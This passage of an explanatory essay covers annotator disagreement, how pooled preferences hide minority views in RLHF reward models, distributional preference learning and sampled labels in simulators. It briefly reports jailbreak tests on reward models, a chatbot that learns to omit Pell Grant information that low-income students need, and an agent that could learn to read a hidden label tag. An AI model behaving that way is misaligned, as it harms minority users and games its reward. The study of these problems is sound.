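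Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want good predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably raise the scores, but it could also remove the disagreement that a perspectivist dataset is supposed to keep, if annotators merely learn to apply the same convention.

### Noise, identity and cost

Critics worry that models will learn carelessness and treat it as a point of view. Bazaid and Zubiaga's data allows a rough check, because they showed annotators 96 comments a second time. People contradicted their earlier answer 6.6% of the time. If all three annotators shared one view and differed only through carelessness, any two of them would also differ about 6.6% of the time. A two-to-one vote contains two differing pairs out of three, so the share of contested comments would be

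$$\tfrac{3}{2} \times 6.6\% \approx 10\%$$

The actual share was 34%, so most of the disagreement must have another explanation, although the estimate could be too low if people remembered their earlier answers. The critics may be right about other datasets. Xu and Jurgens cite 25% inconsistency for several language tasks. At that rate, the same calculation for a yes-or-no question gives 37.5%, which would be enough to explain all the disagreement in the Arabic data. Asking people some questions twice is an easy way to check whether inconsistency could explain the disagreement in a given dataset.

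It is also doubtful how much of the disagreement demographic groups explain. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which traits such as gender and age didn't consistently account for people's answers on less sensitive tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. Adding these traits to models sometimes helped very little. In HS-Brexit, by contrast, the tweets were about people like those in one group of annotators, and ratings differed clearly between groups. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model for this kind of case that predicts individual ratings of offensive text and uses them to estimate the opinion of the group the text targets. It was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings. Where demographics don't help, a model can learn from a person's earlier answers, as the algorithms in Lowmanstone and colleagues' study did.

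*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that collecting several answers per item costs more than collecting one. CIFAR-10H paid its 2,571 participants $1.50 each, or about 39 cents per photograph. At that rate, a million photographs would cost $390,000. Collecting only six answers per photograph at the same pay would reduce that to about $45,000, and Pavlovic and colleagues found benefits with about six answers per item. Many projects already collect several answers per item before merging them, so keeping the separate answers would cost these projects almost nothing.

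Methods that don't use annotators' disagreement can still correct some of the overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), a correction that used only majority labels reduced one classifier's calibration error on CIFAR-10H from 4.29% to 1.57%. But artificial soft labels may not match what people see. Pavlovic and colleagues also tested computer-generated digits that blended two numerals and were labeled by a model. For about a third of these digits, people's majority answer differed from the model's top label.

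A moderator still has to leave a tweet up or take it down, however many answers the dataset keeps. Akhtar and colleagues suggest an "inclusive" rule, which marks a tweet as hateful if the classifier for either group does. If both classifiers predicted their group's majority correctly, this rule would mark tweets A, B and C as hateful but not D. It would also remove more harmless tweets. Because the dataset keeps the separate answers, the moderator can change the rule without asking six people to reread 1,120 tweets. However, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that systems designed for diverse views can still select one acceptable answer and drop the others.

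### A hidden vote in the reward model

Pooled answers can affect an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Many people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, usually without information about who made each comparison. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses.

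*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context. It proves that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

Take the old magazine that six people in ten would throw away. If the only options are to bin it or leave it on the floor, binning wins 60% of comparisons. The standard reward model chooses scores $u$ so that

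$$\frac{e^{u(\text{bin})}}{e^{u(\text{bin})} + e^{u(\text{floor})}} = 0.6, \qquad u(\text{bin}) - u(\text{floor}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and the agent learns to bin the magazine, just as it did with a majority label. A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so the loss of 10 for the people who wanted the magazine never reaches the reward model.

If there is also a storage box, the six who call the magazine rubbish prefer the bin, then the box, then the floor. The other four prefer the box, then the floor, then the bin.

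| Option | Against bin | Against box | Against floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Box | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Floor | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The box wins, although six people in ten would rather use the bin. It is a sensible compromise, but the box wins only because the floor is an option. Without the floor, the bin beats the box by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. The six could also make the bin win by falsely claiming to prefer the floor to the box, which would lower the box's average to 40% and raise the floor's to 50%.

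Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the pooled ranking does harm. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the students who need them.

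How people collect the comparisons also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that the standard method does respect majorities if a single person judges each comparison. But respecting majorities wouldn't save the magazine or help the low-income students.

### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the magazine example, a single score per option can't fit the comparisons. The box always beats the floor, so their scores should be far apart, but the bin beats each of them equally often, so their scores should be the same. The following scores fit perfectly:

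| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Bin | 4 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4 |
| Box | 3 |
| Floor | 2 |

The bin's two widely separated scores reveal that people disagree about it, although the data never said who made which comparison. To measure how much of this there is in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the options' average scores}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average variance within an option}}$$

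An $r^2$ near 1 means the options explain nearly all the variation. Here the average scores are 2.8, 3 and 2, with a variance of about 0.19. The variance within an option is 2.16 for the bin and 0 for the others, which averages 0.72. So $r^2$ is about 0.21, and hidden context accounts for the other 79%.

They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses that Anthropic had collected. In half of these, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. With one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the two without saying which was which, $r^2$ was only 0.53, so the method had detected that information was missing.

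They also used jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, by lowest likely score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

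Learning a range of scores for each answer didn't help by itself, and the model did worse than the standard one when it used the average score. The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that score well on one criterion and badly on the other. The hidden split was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well the method finds groups of people with different values.

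For the magazine, the lowest scores are 1 for the bin, 3 for the box and 2 for the floor, so a cautious agent would use the box. But the method still doesn't show whether the four people would be mildly annoyed or heartbroken to lose the magazine. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone aren't, in general, enough to recover an option's average value, so someone has to ask people how much they care.

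Other researchers change how the preferences are combined. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a proposal to learn several reward models and then do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. This would keep the magazine out of the bin. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, in which the system follows the preferences of one person picked at random. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the magazine would still end up in the bin 60% of the time.

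### Disagreement inside a simulator

Most research on annotator disagreement deals with text and images, and it has had little use in simulators. Housekeep's soft score is an exception. Researchers working with moral labels in text games used people's differing opinions only to check the existing labels, not to train an agent.

Existing simulators would need little new software to use sampling. At the start of each episode, the environment could pick one annotator at random and use that person's labels to calculate the reward, so each object would still have only one label at a time. Over many episodes, binning the magazine would again be worth −3.4 on average, and the agent would learn to leave it alone. Random dictatorship also picks one person at random, but here the agent learns from the average over everyone.

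The agent must not observe the sampled label. If a Unity developer stored the label as the magazine's tag, an agent with a ray sensor would learn to read the tag, which a real magazine doesn't have.

Keeping the same annotator for a whole episode would also give the agent a reason to look for clues. Someone who wants the magazine might also want the old newspapers stacked beside it. If the room reflected that person's habits, an agent could learn to look around, or to ask, before throwing anything away. Each annotator would need to have judged many objects, as all six volunteers in HS-Brexit judged every tweet. Training would probably take longer, because the same action would earn different rewards in different episodes.
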